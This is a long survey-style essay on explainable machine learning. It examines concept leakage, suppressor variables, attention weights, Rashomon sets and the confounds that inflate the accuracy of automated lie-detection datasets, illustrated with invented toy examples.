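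The selector's behaviour can be hard to follow even without a deliberate code. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story", and kept the cases in which the model's prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 23% of these cases for one model and 34% for another, sometimes several words away from the replacement. Graduate students who had studied ten examples then tried to match rationales with the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, which is about chance.

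### Graph networks and the smallest explanation

Self-explaining graph networks have the same two parts, an extractor that picks out part of a graph and a classifier that labels the whole graph from that part. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and might represent a molecule or a group of insurance claimants who share bank accounts. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove that common training objectives favour the smallest part that yields the same label, provided the model is perfectly accurate and its selection is clear-cut.

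They also prove that such an explanation can have zero faithfulness. Suppose that a classifier flags any group in which at least two claimants share an account, and that in a group of three, every pair does. The smallest explanation is a single link. Removing it changes nothing, because the other two links would each trigger the flag. Azzolin and colleagues score faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency S (the verdict survives changes to everything else) and necessity N (the verdict changes when the explanation is altered):

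faithfulness = 2SN / (S + N)

Here N is zero, so the score is zero, even though S is as high as it can be.

That score seems harsh, since the link really is enough to trigger the flag, but claimants might spend weeks disproving one link and find the group still flagged. A second theorem is more damaging because it shows that two different rules can produce identical explanations. Suppose one rule flags a group if at least one pair shares an account, and another flags it if every member shares an account with someone else in it. Whenever both rules flag a group, a single link is a smallest explanation under either. An auditor who saw only these explanations could not tell which rule the insurer was using.

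The single link explains the first rule better than the second, because under the first rule it guarantees the flag whatever else is in the group, while under the second rule one unconnected claimant would cancel the flag. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for all positive verdicts that depend only on the presence of some pattern, which covers many uses of these networks. For other tasks, they add a readable rule-based predictor that handles properties unrelated to the links. The combination performed at least as well as existing self-explaining networks on three artificial and five real datasets. Explanations that are both necessary and sufficient can be too large to read.

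### Concept scores that contain more than the concept

To train both steps of a concept bottleneck model together (scoring the concepts, then computing the verdict from the scores), the builder minimises

λ × error on the concepts + error on the verdict

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) explains that the network can lower the second error by storing extra information about the label in the concept scores. This is called leakage, and it is more likely when λ is small, when the list of concepts leaves out something important, or when the scores can take any value between 0 and 1.

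For example, an invented lie detector for hotel reviews has two concepts, "travelled alone" and "travelled with others". Half of the fake reviews and half of the genuine ones describe a solo trip, so neither concept is connected with lying.

| Review | "Alone" | "With others" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, solo trip | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.02 |
| Fake, shared trip | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Genuine, solo trip | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
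| Genuine, shared trip | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Every concept score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But the final step can multiply both scores by 50, add them and subtract 50, which gives +1 for every fake review and −1 for every genuine one. The weights describe that sum accurately, but the concept names don't match what the scores contain, because the second decimal place encodes whether the review is fake.

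Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage by asking how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. In the version used by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, the score for one concept is

leakage = max(0, I(predicted concept, label)/H(label) − I(true concept, label)/H(label))

H is the uncertainty about the label, which is one bit when the classes are equally common, and I is the part of it that the concept removes. In the example, the true concept removes none of the uncertainty and the predicted score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Concept accuracy is also perfect, so it can't serve as the test.

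Another test retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the cases. This makes the concepts meaningless, so a model that relied on their meaning should do no better than chance, which would be 10% accuracy on a set of images with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and counts any accuracy above chance as leakage.

A low leakage score is not enough to show that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for three types of concept model and 0.0017 for a fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts, so the concepts don't explain its predictions.

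The simplest repair is to train the two steps separately and round every concept to 0 or 1 before the final step sees it. In the example, both sums become exactly 1, so the hidden verdict disappears. Alshami and colleagues found that models with unrounded scores leaked more information, while models with rounded scores often classified less accurately. Some of that lost accuracy may have come from the leaked information. They also found that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying on the wrong part of an image. Rounding doesn't fix this.

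### What correcting a concept tests

Concept models are attractive in practice because a person who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new verdict. Parisini and colleagues regard behaviour under such corrections as the only robust sign that a concept model is interpretable. Suppose the invented detector misreads a fake review of a shared trip as a solo one, scoring it 0.95 for solo and 0.07 for shared. A reader corrects the scores to 0 and 1. Their sum changes from 1.02 to 1, and the final score drops from +1 to 0, exactly on the threshold. The correction erases the hidden verdict, even though the type of trip has nothing to do with lying.

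Dong, Lin and Yang (2025), in *CoPA*, ran this kind of test on a model that distinguishes melanoma from ordinary moles with 86% accuracy, using seven features from a clinical checklist. They corrected one or two wrongly scored features per image, then, separately, made one or two correct scores wrong.

| Change | One feature | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Spoiled | 83.6% | 82.8% |

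Dong and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on its concepts and that its explanations are faithful. The changes go in the expected directions, but they are small. The test set is 15% of the 827 images, or about 124, so the gain from one correction is less than one image on average. With two features spoiled, the model lost about four of its 107 correct diagnoses.

The model scored 77.1% of features correctly, so an average image had about 1.6 wrong features out of seven. Correcting up to two features per image should therefore have removed most of these errors, yet about 16 of the 17 wrong diagnoses remained. The wrong features may have mattered little, the seven features may not be enough for a diagnosis, or the final step may have relied on extra information in the scores. The experiment doesn't show which of these is true, and a leakage test would have helped.

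A model can also respond well to corrections because it was trained to. Some newer models represent each concept as a long list of numbers and are given corrected concepts during training. Parisini and colleagues found that this training produces its own form of leakage.

### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

Prototype models explain a classification by showing a similar stored example. The network converts each part of a new image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the stored example's list. Training adjusts the numbers so that the distances help separate the classes. Two parts can therefore have similar lists because they share something people don't notice, or very different lists even though they look the same.

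In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made a prototype of a bird's head match a different part of the body by changing a photograph too slightly for people to see. They also showed that similarity scores could depend on JPEG compression, whose traces are barely visible. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the similarity of the matched image parts and found that these ratings differed from the network's.

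The paired images are still faithful in a narrow sense, because the network did compute a small distance between them, but they don't show why the distance was small. If a lie detector showed a similar fake review to support its verdict, the reader might notice the gushing tone of both reviews while the network was responding to their length. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021) propose changing an image's colour, texture or shape and reporting how much the similarity falls, but this adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was supposed not to need one.

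### The dispute over attention weights

Attention is a step in which a network combines information from different words. Each word gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where a is a word's weight and v is the information the network holds at its position. Many people have read the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the verdict. That reading is risky even when the weights are exact. If "bathroom" has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.07, while "my", with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2, contributes 0.4. Earlier steps have usually mixed in information from neighbouring words too, so the value at "bathroom" may be largely about something else.

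Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They also found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that a verdict can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever use such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to imitate the original verdicts with different attention weights. These weights helped a simple classifier that looked at words one at a time less than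 the original weights did, so the original weights had captured something about the words.

Neither result justifies trusting a particular model's attention weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained models to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using them to make predictions. As a first check, Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones and retraining, which any developer can do. On some of the datasets in the dispute, accuracy hardly changed, so the learned weights there could not have been important to the predictions.

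## What a feature's weight does and does not say about the world

A plain linear classifier can't contain hidden codes because its weights are the whole calculation, so a complete list of the weights is perfectly faithful. But the list can still mislead readers who take each feature as a sign of lying. Training selects weights that predict well in combination, and a feature can improve a prediction even if it is unrelated to the outcome.

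### A feature that helps without being a sign

Take an invented lie detector for interviews. Let z be +1 if the speaker is lying and −1 if not, and let d be +1 for a talkative person and −1 for a quiet one. Half of the speakers are lying, half are talkative, and talkative people lie exactly as often as quiet ones. The detector has two features. One is a hesitation score, which rises with both lying and talkativeness, and the other is talkativeness itself:

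x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

| Speaker | x₁ (hesitation) | x₂ (talkativeness) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative liar | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet liar | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Talkative truth-teller | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Quiet truth-teller | −2 | −1 | −1 |

With the hesitation score alone, a classifier can identify the talkative liars and the quiet truth-tellers. The other two groups both score 0, so it can't tell them apart, and its best possible accuracy is 75%. Talkativeness alone gives 50%. Subtracting talkativeness from hesitation (x₁ − x₂) gives exactly z, so a rule that uses both scores this way is always right. That rule gives talkativeness a weight of −1, the same size as the weight on hesitation, although talkativeness has no relation to lying.

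Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It helps by cancelling noise in another feature, in this case the part of the hesitation score that comes from being talkative. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) points out that published definitions of the term partly contradict one another. Its own definition depends on x₁ having two causes, which here are lying and talkativeness. The two are unrelated among speakers as a whole and become related only once x₁ is known. For example, every quiet speaker with a hesitation score of 0 is lying, because something other than talkativeness must have raised the score.

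Explanations of single verdicts can be even more misleading than the weights. For the quiet liar, hesitation contributes 0 and talkativeness contributes −1 × −1 = +1, so an accurate explanation attributes the entire verdict to being quiet. A police officer who reads a few of these will conclude that quiet people lie. Deletion tests won't reveal the problem. Removing talkativeness cuts accuracy from 100% to 75%, and a drop like that counts as proof that the feature matters, though it shows only that the feature matters to the model.

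*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may still need the patient's age to interpret the reading, and would then give age a nonzero weight.

### Which explanation methods credit suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the mathematics for a version with normally distributed noise. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ carries information about the label. In the best possible classifier,

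w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If c is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the real sign. People shown only the most heavily weighted feature would then see the suppressor instead of the real sign.

They also derived the results of common explanation methods for this classifier. LIME, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and permutation importance (which measures how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled) all assign importance to the suppressor. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would flip the classification, also involve changing the suppressor.

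A few methods assign talkativeness an importance of exactly zero. One is the activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's score. In the interview example the score is z, so the pattern is 1 for hesitation and 0 for talkativeness. All of these methods use the correlations in the training data. A method that uses only the model can't distinguish talkativeness from a genuine sign of honesty, because a weight of −1 would be correct for either.

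*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 pixels by 8. The two left-hand corners contained the information about the class, and a distracting pattern covered the two upper corners. The upper right therefore had no connection with the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left. At the strongest signal, linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers scored each explanation method on how reliably it ranked the informative pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while the activation pattern came close to 1.

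The scoring favours the activation pattern by design, because it is based on association with the class, which the pattern measures. An exact report of the classifier's weights would lose points wherever the weights differ from those associations. The experiment is therefore good evidence about real-world validity, but it doesn't show that the other methods are unfaithful to the classifier.

### Curves in additive models

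The curves of generalised additive models have the same problem. A model of the blood-pressure disease might include a curve that falls steadily with age, and a doctor would naturally read it as "older patients are at lower risk". Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose a correction called PatternGAM. It takes each fitted curve and tests it alone against the outcome, using

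corrected curve = b × original curve + constant

For a suppressor, b is close to zero and the curve flattens. When Clark and colleagues presented the work in 2026, they described two kinds of misleading curve in a model of hospital deaths. Some were for features with no information about mortality, and others were for somewhat informative features that the model used in the opposite direction. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks and other non-linear models, starting from a local linear approximation such as LIME's.

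Testing features one at a time can miss those that are informative only together. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore want to consider the other features as well and use causal knowledge to avoid the false connections.

Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The glucose reading follows

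glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, 15% of patients have it and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Given a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes works out at about 66% after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate, but only 0.3% after one with 100, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrate lowering the risk of diabetes. The corrected version asks how carbohydrate would relate to diabetes if someone had set the glucose reading from outside instead of observing it. There is then nothing for the breakfast to account for, and its importance is zero.

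To make this correction, the analyst has to supply a diagram of what causes what. For a lie detector, the analyst must already know how lying affects speech, which many people hope to learn from the explanation.

### The case for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues argue that these misreadings persist because nobody has defined what a correct explanation is. The inventors of LIME, for instance, never specified which features it ought to highlight, so whatever the algorithm highlights counts as important. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to begin with what users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement and only then design a method. The researchers should then prove that the method meets the requirement and test it on artificial data where the right answer is known. As a minimum requirement for many purposes, they propose the statistical association property:

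importance of xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ and the label are statistically dependent

A feature's weight can be ambiguous even in an interpretable model. For example, a hiring model that anyone can read might have a non-zero weight on the applicant's sex. The model may be treating sex as a predictor of performance, or it may be subtracting the influence of sex from some other measurement. An auditor would respond very differently to these two cases, but the weight is the same in both. This is a serious gap in the argument that high-stakes decisions need readable models, because reading the model doesn't show what its features mean.

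The argument for having a definition is stronger than the argument for this particular one. In the product example, neither feature is associated with the label by itself, so under this property neither could be given importance, even though predicting the label requires both. Haufe and colleagues list discovering such interactions as one purpose of explanation, so they will need a different definition for that purpose.

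### True to the model or true to the data

Defenders of weights can reply that a weight is meant to describe only the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives from a short set of axioms that a feature's importance in a linear model is its weight. The talkativeness weight of −1 correctly describes the detector, and an explanation that reported zero would be false.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the use. They compared two versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in a feature whose value is supposed to be unknown. The interventional version ignores correlations between features. For a linear model, it gives each feature

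weight × (value − average value)

The observational version fills in values typical of people who share the known features, so it spreads credit to correlated features, including some the model never uses. For example, it gave body mass index some importance in a mortality model trained without that feature.

The interventional and observational rankings each did better in one of two experiments. In the first, each applicant's highest-ranked features in a model of loan defaults were set to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The second simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. The interventional ranking therefore suits a refused loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's model, while the observational ranking suits a biologist, who uses a model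 only to learn about the genes.

The name "true to the data" overstates the merits of the observational version, however, because Wilming and Kieslich's formulas show that it also credits suppressors. For the quiet liar, the interventional version attributes the whole score to talkativeness, which has nothing to do with lying, and the observational version still attributes half to talkativeness and the other half to hesitation.

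The two camps are answering different questions, since weights show how the classifier reached its score and tests of association show whether a feature is linked to lying in the real world. The person judged may need both. Suppose the detector wrongly records a talkative truth-teller as quiet. The score becomes 0 − (−1) = +1, and the detector labels an honest person a liar. An explanation that left out talkativeness because it isn't a sign of lying would hide the error that caused the accusation. But an officer who saw only the weight might start distrusting quiet people. An explanation could easily include both the weight and how often the feature occurs in lies and in truthful statements.

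### Weights that move between correlated features

In the interview example, the data at least determine how the two weights compare. Often they don't. If "my" and "husband" always occurred together in hotel reviews, and equally often, these three rules would give every review the same score:

1 × "my" + 0 × "husband"

0 × "my" + 1 × "husband"

3 × "my" − 2 × "husband"

The third would make "husband" look like a sign of honesty. Real words are less closely correlated, so one combination usually fits the data slightly better, but changing a few reviews in the training set can change which one. The training method also affects the weights. Chen and colleagues note that lasso, which penalises the total size of the weights, tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. Elastic net, which also penalises the squared weights, spreads the weight across the group. A developer may choose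 between them without thinking about explanations.

Removing features one at a time leads to a different mistake. Deleting "my" does little harm while "husband" remains, and vice versa, so both can look unimportant. In simulations, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that most methods of this type understate the importance of correlated features. One remedy is to measure related features as a group, which *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) does for additive models without retraining them. The analyst can choose the groups afterwards. For hotel reviews, "words about the writer's family" would probably be a more stable reason than any single word.

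Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one good credit model may rely more on income, while another, trained on the same data with a different random seed, relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking has to order the two features differently for each model, a stable one has to keep the order the same, and a complete one can't declare a tie. Stated this way, the theorem is nearly true by definition. Their survey of 77 public datasets is more informative about practice. Retraining made the importance rankings unstable in 68% of them.

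They recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 models, which brought reversals below 1% and left interchangeable features tied. But an applicant refused by one of those models needs an explanation of that model's decision, and the average describes all of them together. The lender can avoid this problem by also using the averaged model to make its decisions.

Random seeds matter less for the hotel-review classifier because standard training of a linear model usually produces the same weights each time. Changing the training reviews is a better check. In Qu and colleagues' study, "Chicago" passed this check but still failed as a sign in other cities. Comparing samples from one collection can't reveal a quirk of the whole collection.

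### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Correlated features are one source of a wider problem, the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well but differ in how they do it. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which, as *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) summarises it, witnesses give equally plausible but conflicting accounts of one event. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models in 2001. The Rashomon set contains every model f of a given type for which

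error(f) + size penalty(f) ≤ lowest achievable total + ε

where ε is the loss of performance that the analyst considers negligible. According to the review of earlier work in *VAR* (2025), noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets, and with a finite amount of data it is inevitable that several models will be indistinguishably good. Lie detectors often learn from few cases with doubtful labels, so they are likely to have large ones.

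Models in the set can differ in their predictions for the same person as well as in the features they use. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases in which one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would grant. Even with a faithful explanation of the first model, the refused applicant could reasonably ask why the lender used that one.

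For small decision trees, researchers can list the whole set of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking of features from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 good ones, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. The result was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on one called "anneal" and −0.22 on one called "bank", where the best tree was a misleading guide to what good trees have in common. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the figure for "bank" to 0.64, so a modest sample of good models can correct much of the error.

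Until recently, to produce these lists, analysts first had to convert continuous inputs into yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 40. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives the first exact method that uses the continuous values directly. For linear models with few features, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects a pool of near-optimal models and reports each feature's lowest and highest importance across the pool. In one example, two features received similar scores and appeared nearly interchangeable. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) adds a dashboard that also shows how much the models' predictions differ for each individual case. If the predictions for someone accused of lying fell on both sides of the threshold, that person would have good grounds to object.

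Reporting a feature's importance as a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but the range covers only the models the analyst considered. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found that importance can vary substantially between types of model, so a range computed from trees alone may be too narrow.

If the range for a feature includes zero, some good model does without it, so the feature isn't essential. A range that excludes zero is easier to misread, because a feature can be important in every good model without being related to the outcome in the world. In the interview example, every rule that is more than 75% accurate has to use talkativeness, yet talkativeness would still have no relation to lying. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, however, treats a relationship that persists across the whole set of good models as strong evidence of a real biological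 or psychological trend.

Whether models agree on a feature's importance can also depend on variables that nobody recorded. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) widens the range of importance to allow for these missing variables. Within a group of cases that share the same value of a missing variable, such as income, the ideal rule depends only on the recorded variables. If the analyst can bound how inaccurate the groups' ideal rules would be, a large enough Rashomon set contains them all. The range of importance across that set, after allowing for sampling error and differences between the groups, then contains the true importance with a stated probability.

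They tried this on data from the credit-scoring company FICO. An external risk score was important in every near-optimal tree, the best of which was 71% accurate. When they widened the set to include trees that were 68% accurate, some trees did not rely on the score. They conclude that other, more readable features could easily replace it, though they did not identify any. On four partly artificial datasets, the method's ranges contained the true importance more often than the guaranteed 80% of the time. The researchers knew exactly how much the missing variable mattered in those tests, but an analyst with real data would have to guess.

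## Whether the cues a lie detector learns are signs of lying

A word can have a large weight, and occur far more often in a dataset's fake reviews than in its genuine ones, without being a sign of lying. The way researchers collect truths and lies often makes the two groups differ in more than honesty, and a classifier will learn any difference that helps separate them. Finding out whether a cue indicates lying outside the dataset requires examining how researchers collected the data as well as what the classifier does with it.

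### The record of automated lie detection

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research on programs that judge honesty from written or transcribed words. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 models, and pooled the results of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of truths and lies, was 74.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the average of 71.2% to 77.4%. Individual results varied far more widely, and 99.6% of the variation came from differences between studies and datasets rather than from chance.

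One of those differences is how the researchers knew who was lying.

| Ground truth | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | People describe an object or a video, or take part in a mock crime | 12.46% |
| Assigned but not verifiable | People follow an instruction to lie or tell the truth about their own lives | 38.06% |
| Inferred from plausible evidence | A judge's decision | 13.15% |
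| Inferred from weak evidence | Other people's impressions | 12.80% |

The remaining reports mixed these methods or gave too little information. With the other recorded characteristics held constant, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with assigned labels than with verifiable ones, and 5.2 points lower with labels inferred from plausible evidence. A poor ground truth can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy. Wrong labels lower it, but instructions to lie or be honest may raise it by producing two styles of writing that are easier to tell apart than everyday lies and truths. The estimate for labels inferred from weak evidence is unusable because nearly all of that data came from the web, and the analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source.

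Only 23.96% of the models were tested on an independent dataset, where their accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average. The drop can be much larger, as in earlier work cited by Loconte and colleagues, where models trained to detect false opinions did no better than chance at detecting false intentions.

Newer techniques have helped little. Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) added 1.5 points over hand-defined features, such as the share of emotional words, while plain word counts added 3.1. After further training on examples of lies, transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, beat conventional statistical classifiers by 3.5 points. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, did 1.2 points worse than the conventional classifiers. The review covers work up to the end of 2025, so it doesn't include models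 released since then.

Loconte and colleagues infer that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, partly because methods in which trained people score statements by hand also average about 70%. Close agreement between averages doesn't establish a limit, though. Many of the pooled models also learned from data with the flaws described below, so accuracy on clean data could be lower than the average suggests.

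### The case for simple models built on theory

Loconte and colleagues argue that if opaque models perform only a point or two better, high-stakes users should prefer simpler ones whose features come from psychological theories of lying. An investigator can then check whether the reason for a verdict makes sense. In their sample, only models with hand-defined language features could connect directly to a theory. They also suggest a more modest use, in which a program counts theoretically meaningful cues, such as verifiable details, without deciding whether the speaker is lying.

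The argument works best where the loss of accuracy is small, but the size of the loss can't be determined from the review's data, because embeddings usually come with particular types of model and the data do not separate their effects. A readable feature may also have no theory behind it. Of the models with hand-defined features, 47% used features based on theory or previous research, while 35% used features chosen from the data alone. Even when a feature has a good theory behind it, its link to lying is only a hypothesis until someone checks that liars in the relevant setting behave as predicted.

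### A website's style mistaken for lying

The hotel reviews are the field's most frequently reused data, appearing in 74 of the 289 reports. In the positive half, TripAdvisor users wrote the genuine reviews. The fake reviewers were lying, but they were also paid Mechanical Turk workers who had probably never stayed at the hotel. Any habit of paid workers, such as naming the product more often, would help a classifier label their reviews as deceptive. A highlighted word might then show only where the review came from.

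In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) measured this effect with smartphone reviews. They recruited writers on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Some owners reviewed their phone honestly, others wrote the opposite of their real opinion, and a third group invented reviews of phones they did not own. The researchers matched these with Amazon reviews from verified buyers. For more than half of the matches, they could not find enough reviews of the same model and usually took a review of another model from the same brand. They could then compare groups that differed only in honesty with groups that also differed in ownership or source.

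| Differences between the fake and honest reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66–74% |
| Honesty and source | 84–87% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | about 88% |

Each range covers the results for positive and negative reviews. Most of the apparent skill at detecting lies came from differences between the sources of the reviews. The same type of classifier could separate honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon reviews with almost the same accuracy as when the Prolific reviews were fake. There were no lies to detect in that comparison, as long as the Amazon reviews are genuine.

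Among positive reviews, the word "smartphone" was one of the strongest signs of a fake when the fake reviews came from Prolific and the honest ones from Amazon. But it was also one of the words that best distinguished honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon ones. When all the reviews came from phone owners on Prolific, it was no longer among the five strongest signs. Prolific writers used the word more often whether or not they were lying, so an explanation that highlighted it would mislead anyone looking for lies.

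The experiment doesn't give a corrected accuracy for the hotel reviews, because they cover a different product and come from different websites. Some verified Amazon reviews may also be fake. Ownership is harder to dismiss as a confound, because paid reviewers often haven't used the product. Signs that a reviewer hasn't used it can help a website catch paid reviews, but they wouldn't help against a guest who lies about a real stay.

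### Courtroom videos with labels from verdicts

*Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015), by Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, assembled 121 clips from real trials, averaging 28 seconds each. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) describes this as the only public video collection of high-stakes lies, which helps explain why researchers keep using it.

The researchers couldn't directly observe whether a speaker was lying, so they inferred it from the outcome of each trial. After a guilty verdict, they took deceptive clips from the defendant and truthful clips from witnesses in the same trial. In some cases, they also used a guilty suspect's statements as truthful clips when the police had verified them. They counted testimony in favour of a guilty suspect as deceptive and the statements of exonerated people as truthful.

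One reason to doubt the labelling method is that it would have marked the exonerated people's denials as lies when they were first convicted. Even a correct verdict doesn't show whether a particular clip contains a lie, since a guilty defendant can say many true things in 28 seconds. And even if every label were correct, lying would still be correlated with the speaker's role. Defendants supply many of the deceptive clips and witnesses many of the truthful ones, so a tense face may only mean that the speaker is on trial.

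Lying also correlates with sex in these clips. In *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, Mambreyan counted lies in 64.5% of the clips of women and 26.7% of the clips of men. Labeling every woman a liar and every man honest would be correct for 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%. In a study by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, three people who watched the full videos had accuracies between 54% and 60%, and the best program had an accuracy of 76%.

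In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya tested the rule. They trained a program to recognise a speaker's sex from the video and used its answer to predict whether the speaker was lying. With one set of features, it was 64.6% accurate, against 57.4% for a program trained on lie labels. The program trained on lie labels was better at ranking clips from least to most suspicious, so it had learned something beyond sex. But when they applied leading techniques to an unbiased dataset, the results were no better than chance.

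A ranking of facial cues from the courtroom clips therefore needs to be interpreted carefully. In *Explainable AI for Unraveling the Significance of Visual Cues*, Salah, Elbatanouny and colleagues (2025) trained ten types of classifier on 39 facial expressions and gestures that human annotators had recorded. The best, a neural network, was 88% accurate. Shuffling the values of the eyebrow features reduced performance most consistently across the four best models, and they conclude that eyebrow movements are the visual cues most indicative of deception.

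The reported accuracies are all multiples of 4%, which implies a test set of 25 clips. On that reading, the network classified 22 correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 96%. Its precision and recall imply that it misclassified two of 11 truthful speakers as liars. The most important feature scored 16 points, equivalent to only four clips, and the next two scored 12 points, or three clips each. The ten classifiers' accuracies ranged from 56% to 88%, and picking the best on so few clips overstates its accuracy. Salah and colleagues kept the speakers in the test set out of the training set, so the network could not succeed by recognising individuals.

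Shuffling also doesn't show whether a cue points towards lying or away from it. In the counts by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, raised eyebrows were the main eyebrow movement in 37 clips labelled truthful and 24 labelled deceptive. Yet a police officer who hears that eyebrow movements indicate deception will probably be more suspicious of someone with raised eyebrows. Shuffling can also make a feature look important when it only cancels noise in another feature.

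This analysis depended on human annotators, and an automatic system would have had fewer usable clips. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) discarded 40 of the 121 clips because software could not locate the facial features or the camera was not showing the speaker.

*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether what models learn from such videos carries over to other settings. Teams trained their models on four collections, including the courtroom clips, and were scored on data from a new setting. The winning system was 71.35% accurate. The next two were about 57% accurate, but their F1 scores were only about 8 and 11 out of 100, which implies that they put nearly every clip in the same class. The winning system turned facial measurements into verbal descriptions, then used a language model to rate signs such as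 mental effort and suppressed emotion. Its result is mildly encouraging for theory-based features, but the system had other components, and the competition did not isolate what each contributed.

### When the text may contain no cue

Lying may also not change people's wording in any consistent way, in which case better data would not produce a good detector. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested this with arguments in German and English. They asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth would be deceptive in arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. In two of the three collections, people reported their beliefs both before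 and after writing, in case their own arguments had persuaded them.

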